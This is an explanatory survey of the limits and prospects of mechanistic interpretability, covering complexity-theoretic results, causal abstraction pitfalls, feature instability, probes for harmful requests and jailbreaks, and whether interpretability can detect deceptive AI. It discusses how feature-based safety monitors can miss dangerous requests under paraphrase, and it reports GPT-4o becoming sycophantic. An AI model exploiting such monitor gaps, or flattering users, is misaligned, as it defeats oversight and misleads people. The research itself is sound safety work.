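A list of features is also not yet an algorithm. The curve and clock studies explained how a network gets from input to output, whereas the Claude study mostly identified what was represented at one point in between. The missing boroughs fit Lillicrap and Kording's argument well, because most of what a large model has learned is particular facts, and a complete list of them would have to be extremely long.

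### Can anyone predict a system without running it?

In late 2022 the AI safety researcher Peter Park argued that such work was unlikely to make powerful AI safe, however many features researchers found. His argument relied on computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, but Park thought there was no such shortcut for ecosystems, brains, or an advanced AI acting in a complicated world. If he was right, studying an AI's internal parts could not reliably show in advance how it would behave in new conditions.

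People can understand a great deal about a system even if it is irreducible. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, no general method can predict the fate of every pattern. But anyone can learn that a small shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, and use this to predict much of what happens on the grid. Park conceded that coarse descriptions of a complex system can support sound predictions, and that a fine-grained understanding might be achievable with enough time. A feature for scam emails is one such coarse description, covering the activity of thousands of neurons. Park's main evidence was the failure of the Human Brain Project, which spent heavily on simulating a brain. Neuroscientists who opposed the project at the time called it premature, so its failure is better evidence that the attempt came too early than that it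 could never succeed.

Remmelt Ellen, another writer on AI safety, went further and argued that mechanistic interpretability "does not and cannot" contribute to long-term safety. Ellen's main reason was that an AI's effects depend on how its internal parts interact with everything around it, so any technique for inspecting those parts "is not going to be able to account for most of the effects". In a comment to Ellen, a supporter who appears to be Park made the weaker claim that the field was "very unlikely to contribute to long-term AI safety".

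A commenter on Ellen's post replied that the argument proves too much, because it applies to any program with inputs and outputs. The effects of a payroll program depend on the staff list, the bank and the tax office, none of which are in its code, but a programmer can still read the code and find that it pays some people twice. The commenter thought it implausible that Ellen had shown that no program can be usefully understood, and therefore equally implausible that Ellen had shown this for networks. Another commenter compared Ellen's position to dismissing antibiotics because many infections aren't bacterial.

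The reply refutes the claim that interpretability "cannot contribute" to safety. It does not address the weaker claim that reading a network's internals would not be enough to guarantee safety, which few interpretability researchers would dispute. It also does not show that the work has helped so far. Potts, who defends the field, wrote in 2025 that he still had no success story in safety.

### Which claims failed

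Research has refuted the view, reported by Axios in 2017, that there is no way to get at what happens inside a network. Researchers have read a complete method of addition from one network and rebuilt part of another by hand. They have also found features in a commercial language model that change its behaviour in line with their labels. Nanda's team used their account of the clock to work out which parts of the network they could delete without harm, which they could not have done if the account were a lucky interpretation of noise.

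Robinson's claim about single units has been partly refuted. Some units, such as the curve neurons, have a clear function that researchers can trace through the weights. Many others are as confusing as he expected, which superposition helps explain. He wrongly assumed that if a network's units are unreadable, its signals must be too, but the readable parts can be directions that run across many units. He came close to this idea himself when he suggested looking at higher levels of organisation.

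Lillicrap and Kording's conjecture has not been refuted. Nobody has a complete description of a network trained on a complex task that is short enough to understand, and nobody can write such a network by hand. The most complete explanation is of a one-layer network that uses a single method, while the studies of large models cover a fraction of the activity at one point in the model. Researchers also tend to publish the circuits they have explained, so the known examples probably make networks look more readable than they are on average.

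Ellen's claim can't be tested as it stands, because only safety over the long term could settle it. Park predicts that, in practice, interpretability will be too slow and too limited to matter. The autoencoders were applied to a commercial model sooner than that forecast suggests, but they left large gaps. The proof that Lillicrap and Kording asked for would have to be mathematical, because no number of unexplained networks can supply it.

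## What do the mathematical limits on interpretability prove?

Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that someone look for a proof that people cannot meaningfully understand a network trained on a complex task. Nobody has found one, but computer scientists have proved several narrower limits on what anyone can learn from a network's internals. Experiments cannot overturn a valid theorem, but it applies only where its assumptions hold, so the dispute is over whether those assumptions describe the networks people use.

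### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. This holds for any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others don't. Some critics of interpretability conclude from this that nobody could ever fully understand a powerful AI system.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can always tell whether a program will finish. If a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "yes", it could also be used to tell whether any program P finishes. Someone could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "yes", and run the checker on that. The new program prints "yes" exactly when P finishes, so the checker would do what Turing proved impossible, and therefore it cannot exist.

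A network with a fixed input size carries out a set number of additions and multiplications and then stops. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. As with Bau's 1,000-bit system, this would take too long for anyone to finish, but because the procedure exists, Rice's theorem does not apply.

The theorem does apply to an idealised language model that can write notes to itself and reread them with no limit on time or memory. Even then, it rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program. Programmers can still prove things about particular programs, and have done so for decades.

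Rice's theorem also concerns only what a program computes. Under the theorem, two programs that always give the same output for the same input count as the same, even if they work differently inside. Interpretability researchers want to know how a network reaches its output, so the theorem, though true, does not show that nobody can understand a neural network.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

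Whether the search for an explanation would take too long is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, applied it to the search for circuits. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks that also form part of most larger designs. They defined a circuit as any subset of a network's units, together with the connections between them, and asked two questions:

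- For one given input, is there a circuit of at most *u* units that gives the same output as the whole network?
- Is there a circuit of at most *u* units that gives the same output as the whole network for every possible input?

A proposed circuit is easy to check on one input by running it, but finding one is hard because there are so many candidates. A network of 1,000 units contains about 2 × 10^27 different sets of 12 units.

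Adolfi and his co-authors proved that both questions are NP-hard. This means that a fast method for answering either one would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, including many that people have tried to solve quickly for decades without success. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for these problems, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. The hardness results for circuits depend on it.

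One proof turns a known hard problem into a question about circuits. Suppose ten people are at a party, 20 pairs of them know each other, and the problem is to determine whether any four guests all know one another. The proof constructs a network with one unit for each guest, one for each pair of acquaintances, and two more for the input and output, or 32 in total. With suitable weights, a pair's unit is active only if both guests' units are, and the output switches on only if at least six pairs are active. A circuit of 12 units can therefore switch on the output only if it contains the input, the output, four guests and six pairs, which means those four guests all know one another. The same construction works for parties of any size, so a fast way of finding small circuits would also be a fast way of finding groups of mutual acquaintances.

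Adolfi and colleagues also proved, assuming the same conjecture, that no fast method can guarantee a circuit as close to the smallest size as one likes. A cruder guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times larger than necessary, could still be possible. Under a second widely held conjecture, the search can become infeasible as the rest of the network grows, even when the number of inputs, the size of the weights or the size of the circuit stays small.

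The same three researchers extended the analysis in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means comparing it with the network on all inputs. The problem is still decidable, so this is a weaker kind of limit than Rice's theorem.

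They also found more modest problems that can be solved quickly. One is to find a circuit that gives the right output and has at least one essential unit. A researcher can put the units in any order and look for a point where adding the next one makes the circuit work. Halving the range with each test, she can find such a point among 1,000 units in about ten tests. The last unit added is essential to the resulting circuit, though the circuit may be far larger than necessary.

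### Hard in general, solved every morning

NP-hardness describes the worst cases. A delivery driver who has to visit 20 places and return to the start can choose from about 6 × 10^16 routes, and finding the shortest is NP-hard in general. Delivery companies can still plan routes because real addresses cluster in towns and along roads, which makes good routes easier to find, and because a route that is 2 per cent too long still gets every parcel delivered. Adolfi and colleagues themselves show how to translate some circuit problems into forms that existing software for other hard problems can work on.

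However, a flawed circuit can do more harm than a slightly long route. The driver can see whether she has delivered every parcel, while a researcher can test a circuit on only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A circuit that leaves out one unit may match the network on all of those tests but fail on a rare input that matters.

If the conjectures hold, the theorems therefore rule out any method that is fast, always correct and applicable to every network, but they still allow methods that work on most of the networks people build, or that sometimes answer "don't know".

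### Two explanations of one network

Finding a small circuit may not settle how the network works, because there may be several. This can happen in a network that only has to say whether exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is on. Logicians call this function exclusive or, or XOR. Suppose the network has four hidden units, each of which changes negative results to zero:

- Unit 1 computes *a* − *b*.
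- Unit 2 computes *b* − *a*.
- Unit 3 computes *a* + *b*.
- Unit 4 computes *a* + *b* − 1.

The network adds units 1, 2 and 3, subtracts twice unit 4, and answers "yes" if the total is more than 0.5.

| *a*, *b* | Units 1 and 2 only | Units 3 and 4 only | Whole network | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

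One researcher finds that units 1 and 2 are enough, and explains that the network compares the inputs and outputs "yes" if either is larger. Another finds that units 3 and 4 are enough, and explains that the network counts the inputs that are on and cancels the result if there are two. Both circuits give the right answer every time. No single unit is enough, so both circuits are as small as possible, and no other pair works. Deleting either pair leaves every answer unchanged, so deletion doesn't distinguish the two circuits either.

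In this case the network does both, which resolves the disagreement. Each circuit produces only half of the network's total, so a stricter test that compared totals instead of answers would reject both explanations and require all four units.

Sometimes even that would not help, because a single circuit can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a unit's output is high when at least one of its two inputs is on and low when neither is. A researcher can read the unit as detecting "at least one" or, by treating low as the signal, "neither". The descriptions of later steps will then differ too, although both accounts make the same predictions.

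The general result, which Méloux and co-authors showed in 2025, is that the usual criteria do not single out one explanation. Sun and Toneva report in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This affects researchers whether they start with a circuit and look for its meaning or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network.

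The result shows that passing the usual tests doesn't prove an explanation is the only correct one. How much that matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer can use either account to predict the XOR network's answers, but needs to know about both pairs to disable the network.

Real circuits also meet the criteria less neatly than this invented one. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested whether each of six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour was confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contained anything unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand did well, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

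Sun and Toneva try to avoid the problem by testing whether two models share an explanation without first identifying that explanation. They make variants of each model by changing parts that do not affect the task, then compare the models' internal activity. If two models work the same way, the variants of one should resemble the other model about as closely as they resemble their own original.

They tried this on models that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had written six methods into the models by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting methods scored an average of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting methods. When the task was to find the other name in a sentence, models from the same family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, while models from different families averaged 0.13. This is encouraging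 evidence that differences in method can be measured. But the researchers can't make the variants until they know which parts of a model lie outside the circuit, so someone still has to find the circuit first.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Many researchers rely on causal abstraction to test whether a network uses an algorithm chosen in advance. They change a step in the algorithm and the corresponding part of the network, then compare the effects.

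Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm identifies whether the first or second name is repeated, then outputs the other one. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs the network on this sentence and on one that repeats the first name, then copies the activity thought to record which name is repeated from the second run into the first. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "Kristi". The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

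The pattern may be spread over many units, so researchers first train an alignment map, which reversibly converts the activations into new numbers. They then make the swap in those numbers. Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

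1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions are the strongest, although the team argues that both hold approximately in practice. Together they let the map carry out the algorithm itself. Because every sentence produces different activations, the map can identify the sentence from them, work out the pattern, and, after a swap, write in whatever activations lead to the desired answer. The network may never have represented the pattern separately.

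In the team's experiments, alignment maps trained on language models with random weights scored 100 per cent, although an untrained model cannot do the task. The answers came from the maps, much as they can come from the language model in a brain decoder that receives only noise.

Some simple controls help. The map scored low when the test sentences used names it had not been trained on, so it had learned particular names rather than a general method. Linear maps also scored much lower on untrained models. In the largest model the team studied, with 410 million weights, the linear maps' score rose roughly as the model learned the task.

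Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore avoids the theorem, but only if networks store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends the method, counters that nobody had found a large pretrained language model that non-linearly stores a variable affecting its behaviour, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way.

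Even linear maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model that uses a number *n* to choose between "is" and "are". It chooses "are" when *n* is positive. They imagine adding a unit *g* that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. With made-up values, the two sentences look like this:

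| Sentence | *g* | *n* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | 1 | −0.5 | is |

Now a researcher makes a swap along a direction halfway between *g* and *n*, which copies the sum *g* + *n* from the woman to the man. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman, so the swap raises his by 2, adding 1 to both *g* and *n*. His *n* becomes 0.5, and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The subject's gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

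The team found such "parasite features" in real language models, both for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than the usual ones. They conclude that a correct explanation must score highly on swaps, but that a high score doesn't prove an explanation correct. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that even if a network and an algorithm respond identically to every corresponding change, this may not reveal where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located.

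These results are a serious objection to some published evidence, but they don't prove that networks have no correct explanation. In the gender example, anyone who traced *g* forward would find that it doesn't affect the output. Some explanations also don't rest on a swap score alone. Nanda's team also deleted parts of a network to test its account of how the network does addition on a clock.

### Possible networks and trained ones

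These theorems all concern what can happen in some network. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025), Dmitry Vaintrob argues that this is weak evidence about the networks that training produces. He accepts that cryptographic methods could in principle hide a behaviour so well that no feasible inspection of a network's weights would find it. But he thinks that training produces special kinds of algorithm, because they have to be learnable step by step from data, and that these are unlikely to be as hard to decode as the worst cases.

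He compares networks with ordinary software. Nobody can prove how an arbitrary program will behave in new conditions, but engineers do prove this for important programs, including versions of operating systems. He also suggests that trained networks may have separate levels of organisation. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without knowing the arrangement of its crystals, which affects the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as strain. If networks are similar, a researcher could follow a high-level behaviour such as deception without understanding every unit.

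Vaintrob calls such scenarios plausible stories and says he doesn't consider any of them more than 50 per cent likely. He is replying to people who think interpretability is bound to fail. One plausible way for it to succeed is enough to counter that view, but it isn't a reason to expect success.

The best answer to him is that nobody has identified the property that makes trained networks easier to interpret. Delivery routes are manageable partly because roads and towns have a structure that planners can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues tested several obvious candidates for such structure in networks, including small weights and small circuits, and found that the problem stayed hard. Learnability may be the right property, but that remains a hypothesis until someone defines it precisely and shows that it makes the search easier.

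The comparison with software also has a weakness. Engineers usually design the programs they verify to be easy to check, dividing them into parts with known purposes. Ordinary training does not reward a network for being easy to check. If developers kept only the networks that passed an inspection, they might be selecting for faults that the inspection misses, so the remaining networks would no longer be typical.

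Research on trained networks has to settle this, and some evidence supports Vaintrob. Researchers have explained a few trained networks in detail, which would be surprising if all trained networks were as hard as the worst case. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated search for circuits in vision networks, with provable guarantees that go beyond tests on examples. But these cases are small or selected, so they show that some trained networks are manageable, not how common such networks are.

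### Measuring the gap

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) instead uses mathematics to measure how far an explanation of a particular model can be trusted. Researchers usually read a language model's features from a network that replaces part of the model. This replacement is either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, a similar network that imitates one step of the model's computation. The features are informative only if the replacement behaves like the original.

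Ladner and Althoff first asked whether the most active features stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. They listed the 20 most active features for each version and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If 15 of the 20 carry over, the two lists contain 25 different features, so the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. The table gives the average overlap across layers for the sparse autoencoders of five models.

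| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |

These figures come from a deliberate search for disruptive cases, so they do not describe a typical paraphrase, and the actual worst case could be even lower. The scores also depend heavily on the type of replacement. GPT-2's transcoders scored 0.79 and 0.54, much better than its autoencoders, while for Gemma 2 the autoencoders did better.

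The researchers' most striking example is the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology or biochemistry. When the researchers allowed small changes such as "somebody" for "someone", they found a pattern of activations in which all four dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features might miss a dangerous request. But the search covered every point between the activation patterns of the different wordings, so the pattern they found may not correspond to any actual sentence.

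A search can only show that the features can change at least this much. To prove that they can't change more, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier, a program that calculates with whole ranges of values at once. Suppose that, across all allowed wordings, an activation *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The model computes 2*x* and its replacement computes 1.8*x* + 0.1. Their difference, 0.2*x* − 0.1, lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The verifier thus proves that the two never differ by more than 0.12, without trying individual wordings.

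How the verifier calculates the range affects the result. If it calculated separate ranges for the model (1.8 to 2.2) and the replacement (1.72 to 2.08), it could only conclude that they differ by at most 0.48. That bound is correct but looser than necessary. Verifying networks exactly is NP-hard, so practical verifiers use looser bounds to run faster. Ladner and Althoff ran theirs on a laptop, where it took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer. They got useful guarantees even though the problem is intractable in general.

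For GPT-2, they found a substantial gap between the replacements and the model in every layer, and the gap was larger in later layers. Loose bounds can't explain the increase, because the differences the search actually found increased too.

They then retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder to keep the gap small over the whole range of activations, not just on ordinary sentences. This reduced the certified gap in the layer they tested by about 90 per cent. The retrained autoencoder also used 81 per cent fewer active features, about 14 on average, which should make its explanations easier to read.

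The features remained unstable after retraining. The verifier could guarantee that at least two or three of the original top 20 would stay in the top 20, though the real number may be higher. Some of the instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. If the model's processing changes with the wording, a faithful replacement should change too.

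So far the guarantees cover one layer at a time. To combine them into a guarantee for the whole model, the researchers would need to verify wider ranges of activations, about five times wider in one GPT-2 layer. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, though they also verified replacements for a model ten times larger. A replacement can also match the model closely but have no feature for something dangerous, so people reading its features would miss the danger. Ladner and Althoff measured a large gap between models and their explanations, and narrowed it by retraining. Despite their paper's title, they did not prove that mechanistic interpretability is impossible, and their results set no lower limit on the gap.

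## Can mechanistic interpretability scale to the largest models?

No theorem settles whether researchers will ever explain the largest models well enough for the explanations to be useful, so people on both sides have made forecasts.

### An MRI for AI

The best-known optimistic forecast is in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He pictured an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would probably reveal a wide range of faults in a finished model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would treat a fault with more training, then scan the model again. Amodei would "bet strongly in favor" of interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei worried that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive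 in 2026 or 2027, before anyone had a working scanner.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, replied the next month that planners should "assume it will not work out". They argue that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and that scientists seldom explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. They also doubt that any explanation could be short enough for a person to use. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. They expect a reduction of more than a billion to one to lose the rare cases, where the risks often lie.

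The comparison of sizes, like Lillicrap and Kording's similar argument, is a case against complete explanations, not partial ones. A safety team may only need to know whether the model is lying in a particular conversation. The point about rare cases is stronger, but it also counts against representation engineering, the method Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Its users look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that accompanies a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. A single pattern for honesty is a very coarse summary, so it could easily miss rare cases.

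Their other argument is the field's record. In one of their examples, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but with a different collection of text it responded most strongly to other kinds. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from a decade of such work are "roughly nonexistent". Neither side is neutral, since Amodei hoped that interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage and Hendrycks has worked on representation engineering himself.

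### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said they would do less basic research on sparse autoencoders but would keep using them. Hendrycks and Hiscott described this too broadly when they wrote that the laboratory had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability.

They had tested whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared these with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both methods on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, and then tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources. Some of these contained unfamiliar "jailbreaks", wordings meant to trick a model into helping. Others looked dangerous but were harmless, such as requests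 for synonyms of the key words in a harmful request.

The team expected a probe limited to a few features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Instead, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect, while a probe using a single feature could not even fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe that read activations rebuilt from the features also did worse than one that read the original activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding relevant information.

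The features did help the team notice a flaw in the data, a difference in formatting between harmful and harmless requests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simpler methods can find such flaws too, and that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler probes brought no consistent gain. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". But people can only build a probe for something they have already thought of and can illustrate with examples.

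At the end of 2025, the team made a broader change and gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a network. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Rebuilding activations from features still causes substantial errors, which show "no signs of going away". Models now do much of their work through long written reasoning and tool use, which is far more complicated than predicting one word. Also, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part did.

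The team now starts with a practical problem and tries the simplest method first. Nanda (2025) presented this approach that December in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team does not consider full reverse-engineering impossible, and calls it "one bet among several". Its change of approach is therefore weak evidence about what is eventually possible. It is better evidence about what is likely soon, because these researchers had spent years on the ambitious version and had good reason to want it to succeed. Anthropic has taken a different approach. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new kind of sparse autoencoder that its researchers were developing that June.

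### What would count as reliable?

Nanda had explained his own doubts in May 2025, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He used to think interpretability was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, which he suggests might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He now expects that, without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor tests of a model's behaviour will provide such safeguards for an AI much smarter than people.

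One difficulty is proving a negative, such as that a model has no circuit for deception, because researchers who find none may have missed it. Nanda asks how much of a model they would have to understand before they could rule deception out, and whether even 99.99 per cent would be enough.

He still expects interpretability to help, because it can catch faults that other tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of deceptive models and an internal check misses 30 per cent. If the errors are independent, only 3 per cent of deceptive models get past both. If every model that gets past the behavioural tests also gets past the internal check, 10 per cent still do. An unreliable check can therefore be valuable if it catches some of the models that the behavioural tests miss.

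Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, summed up Nanda's view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". Nanda is less certain than this suggests. He warns that forecasting research is "a highly questionable endeavour", and that a new way of training models could change the field's prospects.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. A scanner that found most faults would meet Amodei's goal for 2027 but fall far short of Nanda's figure of 99.9 per cent. Whether interpretability can scale depends on what it is used for. Researchers might find features in a huge model without covering most of its computation, or explain the model accurately but too slowly to affect any decision.

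### From Dallas to Austin

The most detailed accounts of a commercial model's reasoning come from circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has five steps:

1. Train a transcoder whose features imitate the model's neurons in every layer. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
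2. Run a single prompt, record which features are active, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.
4. Remove the parts that matter least, and group related features by hand.
5. Change the corresponding activity in the original model and check whether its output changes as predicted.

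Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". Tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the state was an intermediate step in the computation. The team also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time.

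The method also showed Haiku planning ahead. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing these features changed the ending. The team found such plans in about half the poems it examined. If scientific discoveries count as returns, this is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns have been almost nonexistent.

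### How much of the model is covered?

Researchers can clearly find meaningful features in a large model, but they have explained only a small part of its computation. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the roughly 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most about 3 per cent of the total. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

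Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the features could replace the neurons without any corrections. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement chose the same next word or word fragment as the original for 50 per cent of prompts. The test left out easy cases in which the model was more than 80 per cent confident, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. Removing the less important parts of a diagram typically makes it ten times smaller but loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explains. The smaller diagram can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The diagrams also show what information the model moved from one word to another, but not why.

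A count of features may overstate progress if many of them are not ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

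The largest models bring further problems. In their November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single word or word fragment. An AI agent may write thousands of them while carrying out a plan. Many recent models also divide each layer into "experts", sometimes 256 or more, and send each input through only a few. If a researcher changes an activation in one layer, the input may go through different experts in the next, which makes it hard to tell what caused the change in the output.

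A reader commenting on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, which might contain a deceptive circuit. Another commenter replied that features people think they understand could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact strengths of their activations. The proposal is also far from feasible, since one participant estimated that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts of models they address.

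### Accuracy away from the example

The corrections in circuit tracing make the replacement's output exactly match the model's on the prompt being studied. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point. The curve *x*² and the line 6*x* − 9 both equal 9 at *x* = 3. At *x* = 3.1 they equal 9.61 and 9.6, but at *x* = 5 they equal 25 and 21. Similarly, a replacement can match the model exactly on one prompt but diverge from it when something changes.

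That is why the researchers test their diagrams by altering the original model. The results mostly matched the predictions. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results. But they picked prompts on which the method had worked, so these tests don't show how accurate it would be on the other three-quarters of prompts.

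Errors may also build up in deeper models. Suppose replacing each layer preserves 99 per cent of what matters, and the losses multiply. After 18 layers, 83 per cent is left, but after 100 layers only 37 per cent is. Real errors could partly cancel out or grow faster, but a replacement that works well in a small model may not be good enough for a large one.

Researchers doing rigorous work can still misunderstand a network far simpler than a chatbot. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, which generalise the clock arithmetic that Nanda's team had explained. In 2023 Chughtai and co-workers published an account of the algorithm these networks had learned. In 2024 Stander and co-workers argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 Wu and co-workers found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them.

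### A billion labels

Hendrycks and Hiscott's best example of how much human labour interpretability takes is a 2023 project at DeepMind. Researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that took part in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance.

AI agents could make such work much faster. If a model has a billion features and labelling each one takes a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to label them all, while 10,000 agents working day and night would need about 70 days. Anthropic already uses AI to label features, and DeepMind's team has made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out. Barez and colleagues describe how an agent might look for a hidden gender bias by checking, without human help, whether a model's activations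 contain information about gender and whether the model uses it.

Agents also weaken the argument that an explanation must fit into a paragraph. That limit comes from human memory, but an agent could search an explanation millions of times longer and answer specific questions about it. People would then need a way to check the agent's answers.

Labelling features is only part of the task, because features also interact. A billion features form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, and the same 10,000 agents would need 95 million years to spend a minute on each. Most pairs presumably never interact, so the agents would need a good method for finding the ones that do. Adding more agents would not make a poor method accurate. Agents can also investigate a model just by questioning it and comparing its answers, and Barez and colleagues report that tools for reading the model's internals have not yet clearly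 improved the agents' results.

Nanda thinks it reasonably likely that there will be large numbers of AI systems doing research before there is superintelligence, and admits that he can't reason well about what they would achieve. His pessimism is about research led by humans. The argument from human labour now looks like the weakest one against scaling, because AI is reducing the amount of human labour needed.

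### Has it changed a safety decision?

In August 2025, Potts had no safety success to point to, and he described a recent missed opportunity. OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering its users. People noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find the cause.

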